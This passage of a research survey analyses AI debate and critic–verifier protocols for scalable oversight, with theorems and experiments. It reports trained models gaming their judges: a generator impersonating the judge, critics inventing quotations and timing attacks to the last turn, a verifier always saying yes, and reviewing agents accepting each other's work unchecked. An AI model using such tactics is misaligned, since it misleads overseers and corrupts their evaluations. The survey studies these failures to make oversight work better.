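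Cross-examination lets Bob question a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate, before he chose which claim to attack. The copy can't communicate with the current Alice. If it answers that "between 5 and 10" leaves out 5, Bob attacks the second claim, which now covers only 7. If it answers that 5 counts both times, he attacks the step from the two claims to the total. If Alice later contradicts the copy, Bob quotes the copy's answer to the judge, so she can't switch meanings without the judge seeing the contradiction.

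If debaters have unlimited ability, this rule extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. But the team suspected that the new game has no equilibrium. A debater wants its answers to be unpredictable to its opponent, but they also have to match those of copies it can't contact. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in a finite game if each copy counts as a separate player, but it doesn't cover a debater and its copies acting as one player, because they can't share their random choices.

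### Flaws that neither debater can find

Cross-examination works when the liar has something definite in mind that a copy of the liar can reveal, but it doesn't help when neither debater knows where the flaw is. Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had come up in the human debates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims the number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these statements is false but not which, so he picks a range at random. Alice divides that range again, and after several rounds he has almost certainly missed the factor.

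*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids the problem by giving up this repeated splitting. Its honest strategy needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people could check. A programmer, for example, would have to document why every piece of the code works, including the parts nobody disputes.

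### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate keeps the splitting, but Bob now only has to say how likely each claim is to be true instead of finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published the first version in 2025. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected an error that the definition of stability had caused in its main theorem.

The debate has d rounds of splitting and a number ρ that limits how sensitive Alice's arguments may be. Whatever Alice earns, Bob loses.

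1. Alice answers yes or no. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns 1/ρ^(d+1) if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, and a rule that both debaters accepted in advance determines whether the current claim would then be true.
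4. Alice earns the gap between this result and Bob's earlier probability if it lies in the direction she named, and loses it if it lies in the other direction. The gap counts at a weight of 1/ρ^k, where k is the number of splits still to come, including this one.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. After the last split, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice earns or loses the gap between that judgment and Bob's probability, at full weight.

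The last step includes a form of cross-examination, because a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the person to judge.

An argument is ρ-stable if, when the probability of each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability of the claim is off by at most ρε. When ρ is small, small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the claim. When two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A claim that needs all q of its subclaims to be true has ρ = q.

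Stability makes it unprofitable for Bob to dispute a true claim. Take ρ = 4 and two rounds of splitting. Alice truthfully answers yes, and Bob says that the probability is only 0.2, an error of 0.8. This saves him 0.8/64, or 0.0125, in the first step. To stay consistent in the next round, he has to be wrong by at least 0.2 about some subclaim, and Alice continues with that one. One round later, he has to be wrong by at least 0.05, and the human judgment then costs him 0.05. Returning to the truth earlier also costs him 0.05, whether he does it in the first round of splitting (0.8 × 1/16) or the second (0.2 × 1/4). An honest Alice therefore earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1), here 1/64, whatever Bob does.

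When Alice lies, Bob needs to give probabilities that she can't improve on. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This fits his view that the original claim is false and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her expected gain is zero.

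Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob has such a reply to every strategy Alice might use, and that it takes only moderately more computation than hers. Her average payoff is then at most the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. This is the third guarantee in the table, averaged over questions, so the judge's payment may still favor the wrong debater on a particular question.

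The proof builds Bob's reply by repeatedly testing his probabilities against Alice's strategy and correcting them whenever she can tell them from the truth. This requires the true answers, so nobody could carry out the construction in practice. The proof shows only that a good reply exists, and that reply may stop working when Alice changes her strategy. The computation also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and 32,768 for five, so each claim can be split into only a few subclaims.

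The theorem requires nearly perfect training. For Alice to be right on more than 95% of questions, ε must be 0.01. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, both debaters must then be within 0.01/4⁶, or about 0.0000024, of their best possible payoffs. The chance that Alice doesn't know the answers to her subclaims, or that her argument is unstable, must be equally small.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise developers to update Bob several times for each update of Alice, so that she trains against something close to his best reply. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used small language models and updated Bob five times for each update of Alice. They also trained Bob directly on the correctness of the subclaims, yet his accuracy stayed near 60%. They attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives the theory describes and what gradient-based training leads the models to learn, and they don't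 regard it as a refutation of the theory. They add that small models and shallow debates probably contributed.

### Picking a subclaim by lottery

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol for the same class of problems, which gives Bob a fixed procedure that doesn't depend on Alice's strategy. Alice answers the question, splits it into subclaims and answers those too. Her sub-answers have to imply her main answer under the agreed rule, or she loses at once. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she also loses, or picks a subclaim for her to split next. After d splits, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the judgment.

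Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a question support some statistical assumption. If she says that 66 papers support it when at most 49 do, at least 17 of those 66 statements are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance (about 26%) of finding a false one. Li and colleagues do the calculation in fractions. If Alice says that two-thirds of the papers support a false claim, she must misdescribe at least one-sixth of all papers, which gives Bob a chance of at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

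If she says that only 50 of the 99 support it, one false statement is enough to change the majority. Bob's chance falls to 2%, and he may have to check all 50 to be certain.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest false statements if the claim is false | Bob's chance of picking one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
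| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column is the fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the theory of computation that works for any rule. A sensitive block is a set of sub-answers that would change the main answer if all of them were reversed. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of at least 0, so that the weights in every sensitive block B add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

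minimize Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over each sensitive block B

Alice's argument is acceptable if the total weight of its subclaims is at most ρ, a condition equivalent to ρ-stability. Bob then picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's main answer is false but follows from her sub-answers, her false sub-answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the result. Their weights add to at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

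For a majority vote, Bob can work out the weights by hand because all supporting papers get the same weight. A less regular rule with 99 subclaims could have an enormous number of sensitive blocks, which might make finding the weights impractical.

After d splits, Bob has caught a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The table shows this bound for ρ = 4. Its last column gives the number of final claims a judge would face without debate if every split had 99 parts.

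| Splits | Chance of catching a false answer in one debate | Debates needed for a 99% chance | Final claims in the whole argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 17 | 99 |
| 2 | 6.25% | 72 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 293 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 4,714 | 9.5 billion |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 4.8 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |

Each debate needs only one human judgment, so this saves a very large number of judgments, but the number of debates still grows quickly with depth. With a sensitivity of 50, two splits would already take 11,511 debates, more than the number of final claims.

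Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgments only by asking for them. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final claims all differ, a checker that errs with probability at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgments. For ρ = 4, five splits (d = 5) and a 1% error rate, the minimum is 1,004 judgments, compared with 4,714 for the protocol. The bound holds even if Bob is honest, sees the whole argument at once and works with the judge. With fewer judgments, the checker would seldom look at some set of final claims where different human answers would reverse the correct verdict.

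The protocol requires Bob to know how the argument fits together, but not which subclaims are false. Li and colleagues ask whether a protocol that used more of Bob's abilities could get past the bound. In other kinds of proof, verifiers gain a lot from seeing how a computation works, but nobody can read human judgment the way they can read code.

### Is honesty really dominant?

Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is correct for Alice whenever the truth has an argument within the sensitivity limit, because she wins every debate if all her answers are right.

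For Bob, honesty is not strictly speaking dominant in a single debate. Suppose Alice says that 66 papers support a false claim and always misdescribes the first 17. Bob's lottery catches her 26% of the time, but he would catch her every time if he always picked the first paper. The lottery guarantees him a minimum result against any opponent, but it is not his best reply to every one. Over 17 debates, it has at least a 99% chance of catching her, so no other strategy could do better by more than one percentage point. Over a long enough series of debates, honesty is therefore very nearly dominant for Bob as well.

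Under these guarantees, Alice never gives a false answer in any Nash equilibrium. She can always win by being honest, so Bob's chance of winning must be zero. If she sometimes gave a false answer, he could use the lottery to raise that chance above zero.

The argument weakens when training reaches only an approximate equilibrium. If neither debater could raise its chance of winning a single debate by more than α, Bob wins at most α of the time. The lottery would let him win at least 1/ρ^d of the debates in which Alice's answer is false, so she can answer falsely at most 2αρ^d of the time. With α = 0.001 and ρ = 4, this limit is 3.2% for two splits and 12.8% for three. For five splits, it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. Rewarding the debaters for a whole series of debates restores the guarantee, but each reward then requires as many debates as the table shows.

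Dominance also doesn't determine how a debater behaves when it can't win. Against an honest Alice, Bob loses whatever he does, so he might always pick the first subclaim. The two are still in equilibrium, and the answer is still right. But Alice could now lie about the other subclaims and win just as often, so her reward no longer favors honesty. If random changes in training lead her to lie, Bob has a reason to return to the lottery, and the cycle can start again. Irving and colleagues had feared this kind of instability. A developer could keep Bob in practice by regularly giving him false answers to catch.

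When the rules assign sides, the debater on the false side is in the same position as Bob. Every lie loses to a perfect opponent, so the debater's reward doesn't determine which lie it tells. Different honest strategies can also earn the same reward, since Alice may have several sound ways to split a true claim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) found that a debater can choose among them to serve other aims while the verdict stays correct.

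Honesty stops being dominant for Alice when the evidence for the truth is weak. Suppose 60 of the 99 papers support the claim and the sensitivity limit ρ is 4. Her honest argument has a sensitivity of 5.5, so she loses every time. If she falsely counts six more papers as support, she passes the test and loses only 6/66 of the debates, or about 9%. She would then survive 17 debates about 20% of the time. Her best strategy is therefore to defend the true answer with exaggerated evidence. A higher limit would admit the honest argument but make false answers harder to catch.

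Training may also have trouble reaching honesty. The team at OpenAI worried that a judge might reward complete honesty without rewarding a debater for becoming somewhat more honest. This can happen here too. Suppose only 33 papers support the claim. If Alice says that 66 do, she wins half her debates. If she says 60, which is closer to the truth, her argument is too sensitive and she always loses. To win more than half, she has to change her main answer to no and correct most of her false statements at the same time. Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable with a dominant strategy than with a Stackelberg equilibrium, but their paper includes no training experiments.

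### What the theorems assume about people

In both protocols, human judgment is a function that gives every final claim a fixed answer of yes or no. The debaters and the judge can query it but can't see how it works. The theorems assume those answers are correct, so they guarantee agreement with what people would conclude from sound final judgments, but they don't show that those judgments are sound.

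Even random judging mistakes can make an honest debater lose. If people misjudge 1% of final claims, and Alice loses overall if she loses any one of 72 debates, an honest Alice would lose more than half the time. An overseer could instead count how many debates she loses, because with two splits an honest Alice loses about 1% of them and a dishonest one loses at least 7%. With four splits the figures are 1% and 1.4%, so it takes far more debates to tell them apart.

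Systematic mistakes are worse, since repeating the debate doesn't reveal them. Suppose 49 of the 99 papers support a claim and people wrongly believe that another 17 do. Alice can say that 66 papers support it and never lose. The sensitivity limit helps somewhat, because without it she would need only one misjudged paper. But she writes the subclaims, so she can look for the kinds of claim that people get wrong. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists this as an open problem for debate and asks whether an estimator could block questions that exploit such biases.

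Making honesty a dominant strategy doesn't prevent exploration hacking, because training can reinforce honest play only if the debater tries it. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for a separate guarantee that the model isn't giving up substantial reward. They argue that if the reward is mostly trustworthy, developers with this guarantee wouldn't have to look directly for scheming, which is hard to define. UK AISI suggests that the rules could let debaters propose extensions to answers that are correct but incomplete.

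## Where trained debaters, critics and verifiers have ended up

Theorems about debate describe how players behave at an equilibrium, but an experiment shows only how they behaved when training stopped. Researchers can observe rewards, verdicts and, on questions with known answers, mistakes. They have to infer whether the players had reached an equilibrium and whether the same game had a better one.

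A bad outcome can have three explanations. The players may have settled on one of several equilibria. An error in the judge or the reward may have moved the only equilibrium, so that no better one exists. Or training may have stalled before the players reached any equilibrium. Two tests would help tell these apart.

| Explanation | One player retrains while the others stay frozen | Training restarts from honest play |
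|---|---|---|
| Another equilibrium | It gains nothing | Play can stay honest |
| Error in the judge or reward | It gains nothing | The fault returns |
| Unfinished training | It gains | Either can happen |

Researchers have rarely run both tests, so most diagnoses rest on indirect evidence.

Most debate experiments also use a frozen judge, which can't learn to ignore the debaters or develop a private code with them. These experiments can reveal lying and errors in judging, but they provide almost no evidence about babbling or language drift.

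### A critic in front of a frozen judge

The first attempts to train language models to debate assigned each debater an answer to defend, and half the time that answer was wrong. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reported no significant gain in the judge's accuracy from this training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first such gain. Because the debaters didn't choose their answers, neither experiment could test whether they would choose true ones.

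*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model's verdicts provide the reward. A generator, Alice, writes her own solution to a competition-style math problem, and a critic, Bob, critiques it. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The researchers sample the judge eight times. Alice earns the share r of votes in her favor and Bob earns 1 − r, so the game is constant-sum.

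One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles and learns from both. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays frozen and can solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The trained model starts slightly below that level but soon passes it. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers.

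| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% | Holds |
| True answers | 77.3% | Roughly level |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The difference in peak accuracy is only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than what happened afterward. A developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that holds its peak is much safer. The comparison pools four debate runs and three runs without a critic, but only one run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues also warn that the results look more certain than they are, because the statistics treat several attempts at one problem as independent.

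Without a critic, Alice learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions did this, and by 60% almost all did. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as it checked less and less. The judge erred by rewarding these comments, and this was not a coordination failure because Alice was the only player in training.

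### When the critic won almost every debate

Adding a critic doesn't solve this problem by itself. In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critiques from Bob, the critic, grew much longer, and Bob won on almost all problems because the judge favored long texts. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

Bob won because the judge's preference for length changed the value of the game, not because the players reached a second equilibrium. In a constant-sum game with a fixed judge, every equilibrium gives Alice the same expected reward. If Bob can win almost every debate with long critiques, that reward is close to zero.

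It also affected Alice's reason to be right. Let a₁ be the probability that the judge accepts a right answer after Bob's critique, and a₀ the same probability for a wrong answer. If Alice is right with probability p, her average reward is

p a₁ + (1 − p) a₀

Alice's reward changes with p at the rate a₁ − a₀. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones after short critiques, but only 2% and 1% after long critiques. With long critiques, being right raises her reward by 0.01 instead of 0.5. She still does best to answer correctly, but the difference would have little effect on training. With eight independent votes on each answer, a right and a wrong answer would both receive zero votes to accept in about 79% of comparisons.

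Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward for any excess. This removed the strategies that exploited the judge most, and runs with different limits reached similar accuracy. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though Alice's accuracy held. The limit may also leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle error, even when a longer explanation would help the judge.

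Bob was still dishonest under the limit. His prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded anything. He pointed out steps that Alice had really skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. He behaved the same way when a different prompt told him to present the strongest case against Alice. His reward was higher whenever the judge rejected her answer, so he lost votes when he conceded honestly.

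Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier math problems, in which the generator's accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism. The debater, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, could already solve most of the problems, which Kenton and colleagues think is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from learning to reason within that limit.

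In the longer version of that game, the critic learned to call a solution correct in its first critique, then attack it in its final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, agreement between its verdicts and the truth fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more correct answers.

The generator's accuracy can still rise, because its incentive depends on the gap between a₁ and a₀. If the judge accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, most right answers lose, but on average they still earn three times as much reward as wrong ones. A judge error again explains the critic's behavior better than a coordination failure does. But the published curves come from one random seed, so they can't show whether other runs would end differently.

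### Different starting points and weaker judges

Kenton and colleagues also started training from a different point by prompting Alice to give a wrong final answer. At first she did, sometimes revealing the instruction in her solution. With the standard judge, training then raised her accuracy to about the same peak as with the ordinary prompt, with or without a critic.

This is evidence against a second equilibrium in which Alice keeps giving wrong answers, at least near this starting point. It fits the result that honest and dishonest play can coexist under a fixed judge only when they earn the same reward. But misalignment induced by a prompt is mild, and training may overcome an instruction more easily than a learned habit.

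To find out whether the players had settled, the researchers matched Alice and Bob against versions of each other from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice kept improving until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there were no clear cycles. This is stronger evidence than a stable win rate, which can stay constant while both players change. The debates with word limits therefore look close to an equilibrium, but the test doesn't prove that the players reached one, since a critic trained from scratch against the final Alice might still find a better strategy.

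Bob may also have stopped improving before he reached his potential. He learned to classify frozen solutions as right or wrong well when the researchers rewarded him for doing that, but he learned slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the true verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or too hard to change. Unfinished training and judge error are both plausible here, since a judge that is hard to sway gives a truthful critic little reward to learn from.

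Another experiment used a weaker judge, with its hidden reasoning turned off and its response limited to under 50 words. Bob now invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice was allowed to reply, the judge's verdicts became more accurate, and Alice's own accuracy rose almost to the level she had reached with the stronger judge and no reply. But she also used capital letters and accusations against Bob in her replies. The game improved Alice's answers but also encouraged both players to use arguments that had little to do with the math.

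### Results without any training

Researchers can look for judge errors with fewer resources by sampling many arguments and selecting the ones that win. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, did this on 28 programming, visual-puzzle and formal-proof questions. For the main results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the output.

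The method simulates stronger players by selecting from these samples. A "best-of-n" generator draws n solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom among N samples, the generator picks it with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, it picks the top one about 18% of the time. The critic instead picks the critique that lowers the judge's score most.

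On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding an unselected critique removed this effect. Selecting the strongest of ten critiques made almost no further difference in any of the three domains. A reply from the generator helped on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on proofs. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many critiques helped a lot, but picking the harshest critique added little except on programming questions with replies.

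One programming example shows how a false argument can produce the right verdict. A random walk starts at the center of a star with two leaves and continues until it has visited both. A wrong solution uses a formula that gives an average of 6 steps. One critique also arrived at 6, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. Another critique correctly rejected the formula but miscalculated the average as 4, and the judge gave the solution a zero chance. The correct average is 5, because the walk takes one step to a leaf, one step back and then three more on average to reach the other leaf.

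Arcadia Alignment's results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, whose preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than training with the judge alone. The amount of optimization may explain the difference. A generator that trains for many steps can learn what a frozen critic misses, while one that chooses among at most 20 samples has much less opportunity to exploit those gaps. Sampling also treats each question separately, so it can't reveal a trick that training would reinforce across questions, such as impersonating the judge. The sampling results show that the judge makes errors a generator could exploit, but not which equilibrium training would reach.

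In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked whether a critique makes the judge's verdict a better reward label. They also trained no models. Their critic could agree or disagree with the solution, unlike Bob, whose reward rose with every rejection. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the generator defends its answer and there is no critic.

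The table shows how much debate changed the judge's F1 score, which averages its performance at recognizing right and wrong answers. The code tasks come from programming contests, and the logic tasks are visual puzzles.

| Task | Generator and critic | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
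| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes are indistinguishable from zero. With a simpler prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more right ones.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in three of five pairs of critic and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critique to read. Five pairs are too few to separate the effect of these conditions from that of the models' general ability.

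None of the players here learned, so none could settle into an equilibrium. A judge that summarizes critiques instead of checking them has a weakness that players could learn to exploit in training, as Bob did when he bluffed the weakened judge. Elasky and colleagues also found that further replies made no measurable difference, but their debaters were untrained and had no chance to learn how to exploit those replies.

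### When the judge and the policy train together

A judge that learns can take part in every kind of unwanted equilibrium, but few experiments with language models have trained the judge. In the prover-verifier games of Anil and colleagues and of Kirchner and colleagues, the verifiers learned from known answers, and many became hard to fool. Other experiments have been less successful.

Guan and Hou trained a prover together with an estimator that judged the probability of its claims. Their abstract describes a collapse into "non-informative equilibria", but the measurements fit unfinished training better. The prover's KL divergence from its starting model stayed almost flat, so training had hardly changed it. In a sample debate, the estimator gave every claim a probability close to 50%, even though it had the passage the claims were about.

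The estimator also had room to improve, and it could do so without the prover changing first because it had labels to learn from. Its loss was the squared difference between its probability and the truth. Always guessing 50% gives a loss of 0.25, while an estimator that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time has a loss of 0.09. A one-billion-parameter model may have been unable to do much better, but runs with three and eight billion parameters didn't settle either, and the largest took four days for 120 rounds. These runs therefore don't show that the prover and estimator had reached any equilibrium.

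*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports a clearer collapse in a model that grades its own answers. One set of weights serves as both generator and verifier. If π(y) is the probability of writing response y and V(y) is the verifier's score for it, the average reward is

Σ π(y) V(y)

The model can raise this sum by writing better responses, or by giving higher scores to the responses it already writes. The paper calls the second outcome "always-yes collapse". Poor responses earn high rewards, so the generator no longer learns which ones to improve. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the model lost about 19 points in 400 training steps and ended well below its starting level.

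If this reward alone shapes the verifier, always saying yes is an equilibrium, because no response could then earn more. Grading honestly and writing perfect responses would earn the same reward but is much harder to learn. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to a policy and verifier settling on an uninformative equilibrium when a better one exists. But part of the problem is the objective, which rewards the verifier for being generous. A falling test score also can't show that training had reached an equilibrium.

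### Two reviewers who stop asking for evidence

In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which two AI agents review each other's work. In each of ten episodes, both agents solve a task, exchange messages and then accept or reject the other's result. The rule allows an agent to accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. But the logs are usually between 3,000 and 17,000 characters long, and each agent can send only about 1,000. The agents therefore have to reject every time to follow the rule.

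After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the truth. Both receive the same reward, 10 points for each correct verdict. About 87% of the work is correct, so an agent that decides without the log adds an average of 8.7 points by accepting and 1.3 by rejecting. The table gives the average reward that both receive.

| | Second agent accepts | Second agent rejects |
|---|---|---|
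| First agent accepts | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| First agent rejects | 10.0 | 2.6 |

As long as the messages don't reveal which work is wrong, each agent does better by accepting, whatever the other does. Mutual acceptance is therefore the only equilibrium within an episode. Luo and colleagues call this collusion, but the agents don't need to coordinate. The behavior is better explained by an error in the reward, which gives credit for good guesses even though the rule requires evidence.

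The agents reached this outcome without changes to their weights. They kept private notes from earlier episodes and usually got feedback that rejecting had been wrong. In the first episode, Qwen3.6-27B, which Luo and colleagues later trained, never accepted without the log. Over all ten episodes, both agents accepted without it 65.0% of the time.

Adding a penalty for accepting wrong work would help only if it were large enough. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting wrong work. If work is correct with probability p, accepting without the log still pays whenever

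λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The penalty has to be above about 11 when p is 87% and above 36 when p is 95%. As the agents get better at their own tasks, they have less reason to check each other's work.

Luo and colleagues instead trained the model with a reward based on evidence. An agent that had received the full log earned 1 for a correct verdict and lost 1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it lost 1 for accepting and earned 0 for rejecting, so rejecting was the dominant choice however often the other agent was right. Training took 192 interactions of six episodes each.

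On ten new sequences of tasks, mutual acceptance without the log fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0% (one of 100). The agents solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87.0% before. Maintaining that rate required a separate reward for solving tasks, because the same weights did the work and the reviewing. In a comparison after four training updates, agents solved 86.7% of their tasks with that reward and 80.8% without it.

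In games where the agents could send the log, the trained agents accepted 92.3% of the time once it arrived, about the same as before training, so they had not learned to reject everything. Acceptances without a complete verbatim copy fell from 47.5% to 33.0% of verdicts, and nearly two-thirds of the remaining ones followed the full log in another format or at least 90% of the log.

Luo and colleagues also paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. The untrained agent did so in 69.0%, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also untrained. Its behavior hardly changed, as one would expect if accepting benefits an agent regardless of its partner. A convention between the two partners would probably have weakened when one stopped following it, as happened when researchers rematched the pricing programs.

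During these tests, the agents still received the original feedback. A trained agent could have raised its average reward per verdict from 1.3 to 8.7 by accepting, so its behavior was not an equilibrium of the game it was playing. It kept rejecting because its weights no longer changed and it seldom acted on notes that favored relaxing the rule. If a developer resumed training with the original reward, the agents would again have an incentive to accept without evidence.
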